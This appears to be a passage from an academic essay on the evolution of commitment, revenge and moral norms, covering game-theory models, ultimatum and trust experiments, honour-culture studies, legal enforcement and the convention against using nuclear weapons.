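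People who care only about the total have no trouble making the sacrifice, but they don't mind who makes it, which leaves them open to exploitation. One of them may stay for good with a partner who always takes the 8, because the total is 10 either way. If a fifth of them are in that position, they average 4.4, while an equally numerous group of exploiters averages 5.6.

Wang and Wu found two types that avoid both problems. A *morally constrained selfish* person values an arrangement only if it produces the largest total and, among those, prefers the one that gives her most. If she is stuck with the 2, she can find someone in the same position and toss a coin with them for an average of 5 each. A *parochial efficient* person also cares about the total, but only with partners of her own type, and places no value on being matched with anyone else. When people can see each other's preferences,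 neither type ever does worse than a rival, however common the rival is.

When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type keeps this guarantee. Suppose the best that two partners can do is for one to get 4 and the other 2, and a morally constrained woman has the 2. If she left and found someone who shared her preferences, they could toss a coin for the better role, and she would get 3 on average. But if only 40% of potential partners share her preferences and the rest always take the better role, she can expect 1.8 from leaving, so she stays. A parochial woman places no value on her present partner, so she would leave for any chance of finding someone of her own type.

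In Herold and Kuzmics's model, people who treated outsiders badly could sustain almost any arrangement, good or bad. With partner choice, a type that settles for less than the largest combined payoff loses out to newcomers who pair off with each other and do better. This result depends on people being able to change partners freely and without loss, which is a strong assumption for a village or a marriage. Wang and Wu suggest testing for parochial preferences by letting people choose partners in a laboratory, then measuring whether they care more about their combined payoff with their partner than with others.

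Partner choice helps some commitments and harms others. A trustor will pick the trustee with a conscience. But a proposer in the ultimatum game would rather deal with a responder who accepts any offer, so partner choice works against responders who refuse low offers.

### What people do in experiments

In ultimatum games, people regularly turn down money. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 sets of results in 2004. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined 162 trust game experiments in 2011. Trustors sent about half of their money, and trustees returned about 37% of what they received. Since the experimenter usually triples the money sent, trustors got back about 1.1 times what they sent.

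The theories make different predictions about dealings between strangers who meet only once:

| | Kinship or sorting | Repeated dealings | Partner choice | Visible commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a low offer | No, if it makes people altruistic | Only as a habit | No | Yes |
| Returning money | Yes | Only as a habit | Yes | Yes |
| Revenge | No, if it makes people altruistic | Only as a habit | No | Yes |
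| Wanting friends to be sincere | No clear prediction | Only as a habit | Yes | Yes |

An altruist accepts any offer in the ultimatum game, because refusing hurts both players. A spiteful responder might refuse a low offer, but a spiteful trustee wouldn't return money in the trust game. Sorting can't easily explain why people both refuse low offers and return money, since Hamilton's rule puts the same weight on the other player's payoff for a given degree of relatedness, regardless of who has more. But Alger and Weibull say that Homo moralis may also refuse some positive offers, so refusals alone don't rule sorting out.

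Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike both having less than others and having more. This explains why people refuse offers and return money, but it predicts that only the amounts matter. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found in 2003 that the proposer's alternatives matter too. Responders refused an 8–2 split 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5–5, but only 9% when the alternative was 10–0. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people also refuse less often when a computer makes the offer. Committing to refuse is useful only when the proposer could have offered more, so the commitment theory predicts this pattern.

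James Cox's 2004 experiment supports the same point about trust. Trustees returned more when a trustor had chosen to send them the money than when they were given the same sum to divide. They still gave something in the second case, so part of what they returned in the first was generosity rather than a response to being trusted.

None of the rival theories clearly predicts the effect of promises. In a game Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson studied in 2004, one person could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to divide it. Investors who could threaten to refuse low offers got better ones and invested more often. Investment rose further when the other person could promise a fair division, and people mostly kept these promises. Frank had expected this, since he thought a promise could activate a person's conscience.

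In 2009, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused an offer gave up only her own share, while the proposer kept his. Some responders still refused. A dislike of inequality can't explain this, because refusing makes the gap larger. Refusing also takes nothing from the proposer, so it can't work as a threat, and a commitment theorist has to treat it as anger carried over into a situation where it has no use.

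### Revenge and sincerity

Anna Dreber and colleagues found something similar in repeated games in 2008. Their players could withdraw cooperation from a partner who cheated, which is enough to deter cheating. They could also pay to hurt the partner more, and some did, which left them worse off. A taste for revenge that evolved for single encounters could produce this extra punishment. But the results don't show where the taste came from, and people who lose their tempers would behave the same way.

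Friendship raises a different puzzle, which a small insurance game illustrates. Two people each have an even chance of being lucky and getting 3 or being unlucky and getting 0. If only one is lucky, that person can share, which leaves both with 2. They average 1.5 each if they never share and 1.75 each if they are committed friends. Someone who accepts help from a committed friend but never gives any averages 2 and leaves the friend with an average of 1.25.

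In this game a person needs to know whether a friend would help if needed, not just whether he has helped before. People say "you would have done the same for me" to friends who never had the chance and probably never will. Ordinary reciprocity gives no reason to help such a friend. The Maasai of East Africa have a relationship called *osotua*, in which partners give to each other only when one is in need, even if most of the gifts go one way. Repeated dealings can explain some of this help, because a friend who is committed to helping is worth keeping alive.

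### Habit, chimpanzees and the Kantian estimates

The main objection to laboratory evidence like this is that people may bring habits from repeated dealings into the laboratory. Andrew Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that if true one-off meetings were rare in the past, it wasn't worth evolving a separate way of handling them. Supporters of commitment have three replies. First, a person could defect at the first meeting and start cooperating once it was clear there would be more, which would work better than treating every stranger as a long-term partner. Second, experiments by Pedro Dal Bó show that people readily distinguish games that are likely to continue from games that aren't. Third, even among neighbours, chances to save or betray someone may be too rare for reciprocity to have much effect.

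These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it. A person can know that a game will end and still feel angry. Steven Levitt and John List have also argued that people follow norms more in the laboratory because they know researchers are watching. Students in rich Western countries are unusual too. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, offers and minimum acceptable offers were mostly lower than among such students, though people outside the West also considered some offers unfair.

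Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello found in 2007 that chimpanzees in a simplified ultimatum game accepted nearly any offer that gave them something, whereas humans often reject low offers. Chimpanzees in a group are about as closely related as human hunter-gatherers in a group, and they also deal with each other repeatedly, so kinship and repetition don't by themselves explain the difference. Commitment might, because a threat to refuse only works on a proposer who can foresee the refusal, and humans are much better at working out what others will do. But reciprocity may need some of the same abilities. Tim Clutton-Brock has argued that animals rarely trade favours over time because they lack the language to arrange it.

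Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, tried to measure the competing motives directly. They had people play social dilemmas in a laboratory and estimated the preferences that best fitted their choices. Two or three types of preferences described the participants well. Each type gave some weight to the Kantian question of what would happen if the other person did the same, combined with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both. Sorting predicts the Kantian concern but not the dislike of being behind, which would make a responder refuse a low offer. The types are less certain than the Kantian concern they share, because a 2021 draft of the same study found two types, one of them spiteful.

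### Whether the commitment is visible enough

Supporters of the commitment explanation accept that mimics are a problem, but propose studying behaviour first and asking later how people show that they are committed. This risks circular reasoning, because the behaviour may end up as the evidence that commitments are visible, when that visibility is supposed to explain the behaviour.

Fehr and Fischbacher ran a more direct test in 2003 by letting proposers see which offers a responder had accepted or refused before. Responders insisted on more than they did when their record was hidden. This shows that people expect to gain by being known to refuse low offers, but the responders may have been building a reputation deliberately. As in the chain store game, refusing in order to build a reputation makes sense only if some people really would refuse without that motive, and responders did refuse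 low offers when nobody could see their record.

Supporters also say that proposers need to spot a committed responder only some of the time. But at the 55% accuracy that observers managed with photographs, refusing was worthwhile only for offers below about 9% of the money, and people in Falk and colleagues' experiment were refusing offers of 20%. Refusing those offers would be worthwhile only if proposers were right more than 62% of the time. They might manage this with people they had known for years or heard stories about, but a photograph of a stranger isn't enough.

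## How group norms keep costly threats and promises credible

A stranger's appearance reveals little about his temper, but people can often find out which family, village or gang he belongs to. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Negative Reciprocity*, imagine a stranger on an Indian train who tries to learn a passenger's surname and family village. Those facts are harder to disguise than personal qualities, and if the passenger's family or village is known for taking revenge, the stranger has a reason not to cheat him. In this model, outsiders know roughly how vengeful a group is but nothing about the individual they are dealing with.

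A group's commitment to revenge is easier to see than an individual's but harder to maintain, because the whole group benefits from its reputation while the burden of revenge falls on whichever member an outsider has just cheated.

### Why a taste for revenge wears away

Friedman and Singh start from a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A lone defector gets 2 and the victim gets −1. As in their trust game, a victim with a temper of strength v spends v on revenge and inflicts harm of v/c, where c is the cost of inflicting one unit. The cheat is left with 2 − v/c and the victim with −1 − v. If a share s of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

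$$\text{cooperate: } s - (1+v)(1-s), \qquad \text{defect: } \left(2 - \tfrac{v}{c}\right)s.$$

When v is greater than c, cooperating pays better once

$$s > \frac{1 + 1/v}{1 + 1/c}.$$

With c at ½, the threshold depends on people's tempers as follows:

| Temper (v) | Cheat is left with | Victim is left with | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 89% |
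| 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 67% |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 50% |

If v is 1 and more than two-thirds of people cooperate, cooperation spreads until everyone does. Below two-thirds it collapses.

But tempers can also change. When 95% of people cooperate, a cooperator with temper v averages 0.9 − 0.05v. Someone with a temper of 1 gets 0.85, someone with a temper of 0.5 gets 0.875, and someone who never retaliates gets 0.9. Cheats respond to the average temper, so a person who softens avoids the full loss from her own retaliation while barely weakening deterrence. Everyone therefore has a reason to soften. By the time the average temper falls to 0.54, the threshold has passed 95%, cooperation collapses and everyone gets 0.

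A temper that makes people punish cheats, even at a loss to themselves, would last if nobody cheated, since nobody would then have to act on it. But some people will always cheat by mistake or because they have misjudged whom they are dealing with. Repeated dealings can keep neighbours honest without such a temper, but they don't help with an outsider one will never meet again.

### What a norm adds

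In Friedman and Singh's solution, the group disciplines its own members. Their main example is *izzat*, the code of honour among the Jats, a formerly herding people of northern India. The anthropologist Joyce Pettigrew described it as combining gifts in return for gifts with "an eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth". In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat lowers the victim's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1. Izzat therefore calls for harm of 2 in return, which costs the avenger 1 when c is ½.

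In the model, the group prescribes a level of revenge v_n, and a member who takes only v loses status worth

$$\frac{(v_n - v)^2}{2a}$$

in fitness. The number a measures the group's tolerance, so a small a means strict enforcement. Suppose the norm is 1.5 and a is 0.5. A member whom an outsider has cheated then faces these losses, on top of what the cheat took:

| Revenge taken (v) | Cost of the revenge | Lost status | Total |
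|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

She does best by taking revenge of 1. In general, members choose revenge of v_n − a, because falling slightly short of their neighbours' expectations loses them little status, while taking a little less revenge is noticeably less burdensome. For members to take revenge equal to the harm, this group's norm has to call for one and a half times the harm.

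Punishing the timid must do little harm to the punishers, or each member would leave it to others and the original problem would return. Lowering a member's status meets this requirement. The group allocates the better house sites, fishing places and marriage partners by status, so what one member loses, the others gain. If everyone takes revenge of 1 under a norm of 1.5, each person loses 0.25 for her own shortfall and gains 0.25 from the others' shortfalls. Groups can also shun a member who breaks the norm. This causes a larger total loss because some useful partnerships never form, but the loss falls mainly on the shunned member.

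Friedman and Singh assume the link between revenge and status instead of deriving it. If people gain status when others lose it, they have a reason to report a neighbour's cowardice whether or not the report is true.

### Which norms spread

People learn what their group expects within weeks or months. Norms change over years or decades, as groups copy more successful neighbours or conquer weaker ones. The inborn capacity for anger, which limits what any norm can get people to do, changes over generations. A norm can outlast the people who hold it, as when a street gang keeps its code after its membership has turned over several times.

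A norm spreads if it gives the group's members a higher average fitness than other groups have. Let f be the chance that an outsider cheats a member, which falls as the group's reputation grows. The gains and losses of status cancel out, so average fitness is

$$(1-f) - f(1+v) = 1 - f\,(2+v).$$

More vengefulness lowers f but makes each act of revenge more harmful to the avenger. Friedman and Singh's worked example sets f = exp(−v/b), where a larger b means that outsiders are harder to deter. They conclude that a group does best at v = b − 2, and the published version, *Negative reciprocity* (2004), repeats this. But with that formula, the group does worst at b − 2. If b is 5, fitness is −1 with no vengefulness, −1.74 at a level of 3, and 0.60 at a level of 20, and it keeps rising towards 1. The formula therefore sets no upper limit on how vengeful a group should be, because a fierce enough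 reputation would deter every cheat and nobody would have to take revenge. Schelling likewise argued that an oversized threat wastes nothing if it is certain to work.

The example needs some cheating that no reputation can prevent. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, do include such mistakes but drop them when they solve for the best level. As an illustration, suppose 10% of outsiders cheat whatever the group's reputation, and the rest respond to it, so that f = 0.1 + 0.9exp(−v):

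| Average vengefulness (v) | Outsiders who cheat | Group's average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1.00 |
| 1 | 43% | −0.29 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.11 |
| 3.76 | 12% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.00 |

The best level is now about 3.76. If a is 0.5, the norm that produces it is 4.26, so the stable norm is still higher than the revenge people take. The gain is smaller than it appears from the first and fourth rows, because members of a group that nobody fears could cheat outsiders instead of cooperating, and would then get 0 against another cheat. Measured against that 0, the best norm is worth 0.30, and a group whose members take revenge of less than about 1.6 would do better not cooperating with outsiders at all.

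In the repaired example, the best level of vengefulness depends on why outsiders are dangerous. If they are harder to deter, so that the same effect takes 1.5 times as much vengefulness, the best level rises from 3.76 to about 5.3. But if 15% of outsiders cheat regardless instead of 10%, it falls to about 3.2, because the group loses more from revenge that deters nobody. Friedman and Singh predict that vengefulness varies with how hostile a group's surroundings are. This prediction is useful only if researchers can distinguish hostile neighbours who can be deterred from those who can't.

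### Getting started and keeping impostors out

A norm for dealing with outsiders is no use to a group whose members barely get angry, since revenge that costs a cheat less than he gained doesn't deter him. Friedman and Singh call this the threshold problem. Their answer is that small amounts of temper first became useful among neighbours who expected to meet again. Suppose each values the next dealing at δ times the present one, and a cheated neighbour never cooperates again. Cooperating is then better than cheating if

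$$\delta > \frac{c - v}{2c - v}.$$

When c is ½, δ must be above 0.5 with no temper, above 0.33 with a temper of 0.25, and above 0.17 with a temper of 0.4. Each small increase in temper therefore makes a few more neighbours honest, which can make up for its disadvantages. According to Friedman and Singh, these repeated dealings are needed only temporarily, but the norm is always needed.

The comparison is helpful, but the argument depends on people having the same temper in both settings. If they were quick to anger with neighbours but calm with strangers, practice on neighbours wouldn't help the group's reputation among strangers.

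Outsiders can also pretend to belong to a feared group. In the illustration, an impostor who passes for a member of the group at 3.76 meets just as few cheats as a real member but never takes revenge. He averages 0.76, compared with 0.30 for a real member. A real member who failed to take revenge would lose status in the group, but the impostor has none to lose. He also damages the group's reputation, because anyone who cheats him goes unpunished.

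Friedman and Singh suggest that groups protect their signs of membership from imitators by requiring signs that are unpleasant to acquire, such as tattoos, by changing signs that others copy, or by punishing impostors. In Indian villages, higher castes enforced dress codes that lower castes could not safely imitate. In towns, where people don't know each other, families more often redefined themselves as members of a higher caste. So this protection seems to weaken where strangers meet most often.

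People without groups lack this protection. In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh used a different formula for how well people read tempers, and found an equilibrium in which vengeful and placid people in a large population do equally well. They left open whether a population would return to this mixture after a disturbance, and whether the mixture would last if placid people evolved to look vengeful.

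### Whether norms can sustain almost anything

A group that can lower a member's status for taking too little revenge could do the same for breaking an arbitrary food taboo. Members would comply to avoid losing status, whether or not the rule did anyone any good. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the general point in the title of a 1992 paper, where they wrote that punishment allows cooperation "or anything else" to evolve. Friedman and Singh acknowledge that when group members can punish one another with little loss to themselves, the set of possible outcomes is "larger even than in the 'folk theorem'", the result that repeated games between patient players have a very wide range of equilibria. Herold and Kuzmics's discriminating preferences raised the same difficulty.

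Competition between groups is thought to narrow the range of norms that persist. Henrich (2004) argues that the way people learn from one another produces several stable patterns of behaviour, some good for the group, and also a process that can favour the good ones. A harmful rule might last long within a village but disappear when neighbouring villages outcompete that village.

This explanation depends on how strongly groups compete. Groups must differ, keep their differences when people move or marry between them, and succeed or fail because of those differences. A rule about fish that does little harm could survive such competition for centuries. The theory is more convincing for norms about revenge, which can decide whether a family keeps its herd or its lives, but even there the formulas can't predict how much revenge to expect until someone has measured how outsiders react. The evidence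 can test a weaker claim, that people whose ancestors needed a fierce reputation hold norms that demand one.

### Insults in Michigan

The best-known evidence comes from the American South. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that herders from the fringes of Britain settled much of the region when the law was weak and livestock was easy to steal. A man had to show that he would retaliate against any affront, and this habit persisted after herding declined.

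Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested this in 1996 with white male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan. In the first of three experiments, with 83 students, a man working for the researchers insulted some participants as they squeezed past him in a narrow corridor. He slammed a filing cabinet drawer, bumped them with his shoulder and called them an obscene name. Observers judged 65% of the insulted northerners to be more amused than angry, but only 15% of the insulted southerners. The students then wrote an ending to a story about a man who makes advances to another man's fiancée. Three-quarters of the insulted southerners ended it with violence or a threat of violence, compared with a quarter of the southerners who had not been insulted. The insult had no such effect on northerners.

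In the second experiment, the researchers measured hormones in saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up by 79% in insulted southerners and 42% in southerners who weren't insulted. In northerners, it went up by 33% with the insult and 39% without it. Testosterone, which rises before contests, went up by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4% to 6% in everyone else.

The third experiment was a game of chicken in which a very large man walked down the middle of the corridor towards the participant, with room for only one to pass. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about 2.7 metres away, sooner than northerners did. Insulted southerners waited until he was about 0.9 metres away. The politeness of the uninsulted southerners also fits a norm of answering insults, because people who expect others to answer every slight have good reason to avoid giving one.

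These groups were small, and southerners who go to university in Michigan may differ from those who stay in the South. Some other measures, such as a word-completion task, showed no regional difference. The experiments measured reactions to an insult but could not test whether such reactions deter anyone, because the man in the corridor was acting on instructions.

Other studies examine the norm more directly. In 1997 Cohen and Nisbett sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters he had killed a man who had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight, and in others he had stolen cars. Southern and western employers replied more warmly than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. This is close to what Friedman and Singh assume, since a man who defends his honour in the South or West loses less standing than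 he would elsewhere. Joseph Vandello, Cohen and Sean Ransom reported in 2008 that southern men overestimated how aggressive their peers were. Men in a group whose norm required more revenge than people take would have much the same impression, although in the model people know the norm correctly.

### Homicide and herding

In *A History of Violence* (2014), Pauline Grosjean looked for traces of the same history by comparing the settlement of American counties in the 1790 census with their homicide rates about two centuries later. Counties that had more Scottish and Scots-Irish settlers have higher homicide rates today, but only in the South. The link is strongest among white offenders and where formal institutions were historically weak. Grosjean argues that the settlers took the same culture everywhere, but it died out where courts and police made it unnecessary.

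That fits a norm that adapts to its surroundings better than it fits an inherited temper, which should have appeared in the north as well. But the settlers chose where to live, and the land and poverty they found there could have raised homicide in other ways. The 1790 census didn't ask where people came from, so researchers have to infer their origins from surnames. In 2000 Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin also challenged an earlier argument that the southern counties best suited to herding have the most homicides. They reanalysed the rural counties and found no clear link between herding and homicide after accounting for white poverty.

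Friedman and Singh's model also does not match Nisbett and Cohen's finding that the South's extra homicides among whites came mainly from arguments, often between people who knew each other, and not from robberies and other crimes. The norm in the model concerns outsiders, and Friedman and Singh assume that neighbours keep the peace by other means. Their formula therefore leaves out the harm an honour code does when it leads to killings between neighbours.

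High homicide rates don't by themselves show that deterrence fails, because a feared group has fewer but more violent quarrels, and homicide rates count only the deaths. In the illustration above, raising vengefulness from 1 to 3.76 cuts the share of outsiders who cheat from 43% to 12%, but each cheater suffers nearly four times the harm. The average harm inflicted per meeting therefore rises from 0.86 to 0.91.

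The 2021 working paper by Cao, Enke and colleagues, whose work on the descendants of herders appears above, covers far more of the world. It combines ethnographic records of how much each people had relied on herding with a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which asked about willingness to take revenge. The evidence comes from many regions, so the result can't depend on some peculiarity of the Scots-Irish. But neighbouring peoples share religions, languages and wars as well as ways of farming, so the survey has far fewer independent cases than respondents. Answering a question about revenge also carries none of the risks of taking it, and the survey can't separate a personal taste for revenge from knowledge of what one's relatives would think, which is the main question for the theory of norms.

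### Law and trustworthiness

Groups help make promises credible as well as threats, and courts can too. Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck argued in *More Order with Less Law* (2001) that a moderate amount of legal enforcement can be worse than either less or more, because it removes the reward for honesty without making dishonesty unprofitable.

A version of the trust game illustrates the mechanism. Both players get 0.3 if the trustor stays out and 0.6 if the trustee keeps the contract. If the trustee breaks it, he gets 1 and the trustor gets nothing, but with probability q a court catches him and makes him pay the trustor 0.6. A trustee who cheats therefore expects 1 − 0.6q, and the trustor expects 0.6q. Trustors can recognise honest people, who always keep their contracts.

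| Chance that the court catches a cheat | Trustor's payoff from a cheat | Whom trustors deal with | Honest trustee gets | Dishonest trustee gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | Honest people only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.36 | Anyone | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.54 if cheated | Anyone | 0.6 | 0.6, by keeping the contract |

Honesty spreads when courts are weak, because trustors have to judge character, while strong courts make everyone keep contracts for fear of being caught. If the chance of catching a cheat is 60%, trustors are protected well enough to stop caring whom they deal with, and cheats do slightly better than honest people. Honesty then dies out, and each pair earns a total of 1 instead of the 1.2 it could have earned.

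In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet and colleagues gave people contracts with a low, medium or high chance of enforcement. As predicted, people behaved more honestly when enforcement was weak than when it was moderate. But the experiment shows what people learn within a session, while the argument is about what kind of person becomes common over many years. The case for weak law also depends, again, on trustors being able to recognise honest people. If they can't, trustors under a weak court trust nobody and stay out, with a payoff of 0.3.

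The same reasoning can apply to revenge. Friedman and Singh note that courts and police make it easier for a victim to harm a culprit, but the victim still has to complain and testify. Where the law works only partly, honour for avengers may fade before the police can replace them. Grosjean found that honour cultures faded where institutions were strong, but this doesn't show what happened where they were only partly effective.

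### Norms that seem to come from outside

An honour code applies to members of the group, and everyone understands that other people have other codes. Many moral rules, however, feel as if they apply to everyone. Someone who thinks it wrong to leave a baby alone in a house usually thinks it wrong for everybody, whatever they or their culture prefer. Four- to six-year-olds already treat moral judgements differently from tastes. In one study they often agreed that grapes are yummy only "for some people", but not that helping is good only for some. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls such moral norms *externalised*, because people experience them as demands imposed on themselves and everyone else. In 2018 he proposed that this feeling evolved because it helps cooperators find one another. On his account, a person who applies the same rule to herself and to others will both keep it and avoid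 people who don't.

Stanford left open how people learn which norms others hold. In *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, Khan answers that people commit themselves to a norm whenever they judge others by it. A woman who tells a friend that a neighbour was wrong to leave his baby alone has in effect promised not to do the same, because the rule applies to her too. If she then leaves her own baby alone, her friend will see her as a hypocrite as well as a careless parent, and may stop dealing with her.

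Khan illustrates this with a stag hunt. Two hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. If being known as a hypocrite lowers a hunter's payoff by 2, a woman who has condemned people for abandoning the hunt gets 0 from hunting hares when her partner hunts the stag and −1 when he doesn't. Hunting the stag gives her 3 and 0 in those cases, so she does it whatever she expects of him, and he can safely join her. Any reduction greater than 1 would have the same effect.

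Condemning others strengthens a commitment only if people punish hypocrisy more than the bad act alone. Jillian Jordan and colleagues found in 2017 that people judged someone who condemned an act and then committed it more harshly than someone who committed it without saying anything about it. People who admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned escaped the extra blame, which suggests that observers object to the false signal rather than the weakness. Condemning others was also more convincing than a plain statement such as "I don't do that".

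The last finding is helpful but also awkward, because it implies that cheats have a reason to condemn wrongdoing loudly. Khan accepts that anyone can lie about their morals, and Khan's account relies on exclusion to keep most people honest. In a large town, where the friend may never hear about the baby, Khan suggests that honesty has to depend more on guilt, which liars feel less. A universal rule is more useful among strangers than a code like izzat, because listeners can tell that the speaker has bound herself without knowing her village, rank or role. This explains why externalised norms are useful now, but the experiments on hypocrites don't show that the norms evolved for that reason.

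### The convention against using nuclear weapons

Norms that no court enforces can bind governments. Schelling's example in his Nobel lecture in December 2005 was the norm against using nuclear weapons. He said the most spectacular event of the previous half century was "one that did not occur", since nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty.

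Schelling attributed the record of nuclear weapons going unused in war since 1945 partly to a convention that they are different from all other weapons, however small they are. The American government at first tried to prevent this convention. Secretary of State Dulles said in 1953 that the United States had to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them as one would use a bullet. But by 1964 President Johnson was insisting that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon.

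Both sides can recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit without discussing it, even though the physical difference between a very small nuclear bomb and a large conventional one doesn't justify such a sharp distinction. Limits such as "only small ones" or "only against troops" lack this advantage, because once the first nuclear weapon has been used, there is no other obvious place to stop. A wage demand based on a cost-of-living formula is hard to reduce slightly for the same reason.

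Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons. Israel didn't use them against the Egyptian army in 1973, nor did Britain against Argentina in 1982 or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and none of those opponents could have replied in kind. But the weapons may have been of little military use in those wars, and Egypt had a nuclear-armed ally, so these cases don't show that the convention against using nuclear weapons was the reason. Schelling thought the convention mattered because a government that broke it would face general condemnation and destroy a restraint that protected its own cities. He regretted the United States Senate's 1999 rejection of the treaty banning nuclear tests because he thought near-universal support for the treaty would have strengthened the convention.

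The convention against using nuclear weapons makes a country's unspoken promise not to use them more credible, but it weakens threats to use them. A nuclear power that threatens a small country must also convince it that the nuclear power would accept the consequences of breaking the convention. Japan or Germany can therefore worry less about such threats, but can also rely less on an ally's promise to use nuclear weapons in their defence.

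Public support for the convention against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than the record of non-use suggests. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans read about an imagined war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% approved of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city instead, and roughly as many approved when expected civilian deaths rose from 100,000 to 2 million. Respondents risked nothing by answering, and presidents have had to consider allies, enemies and the next crisis. But if the survey is a fair guide, a president who broke the convention might lose little standing at home, and most of the penalty would have to come from abroad.
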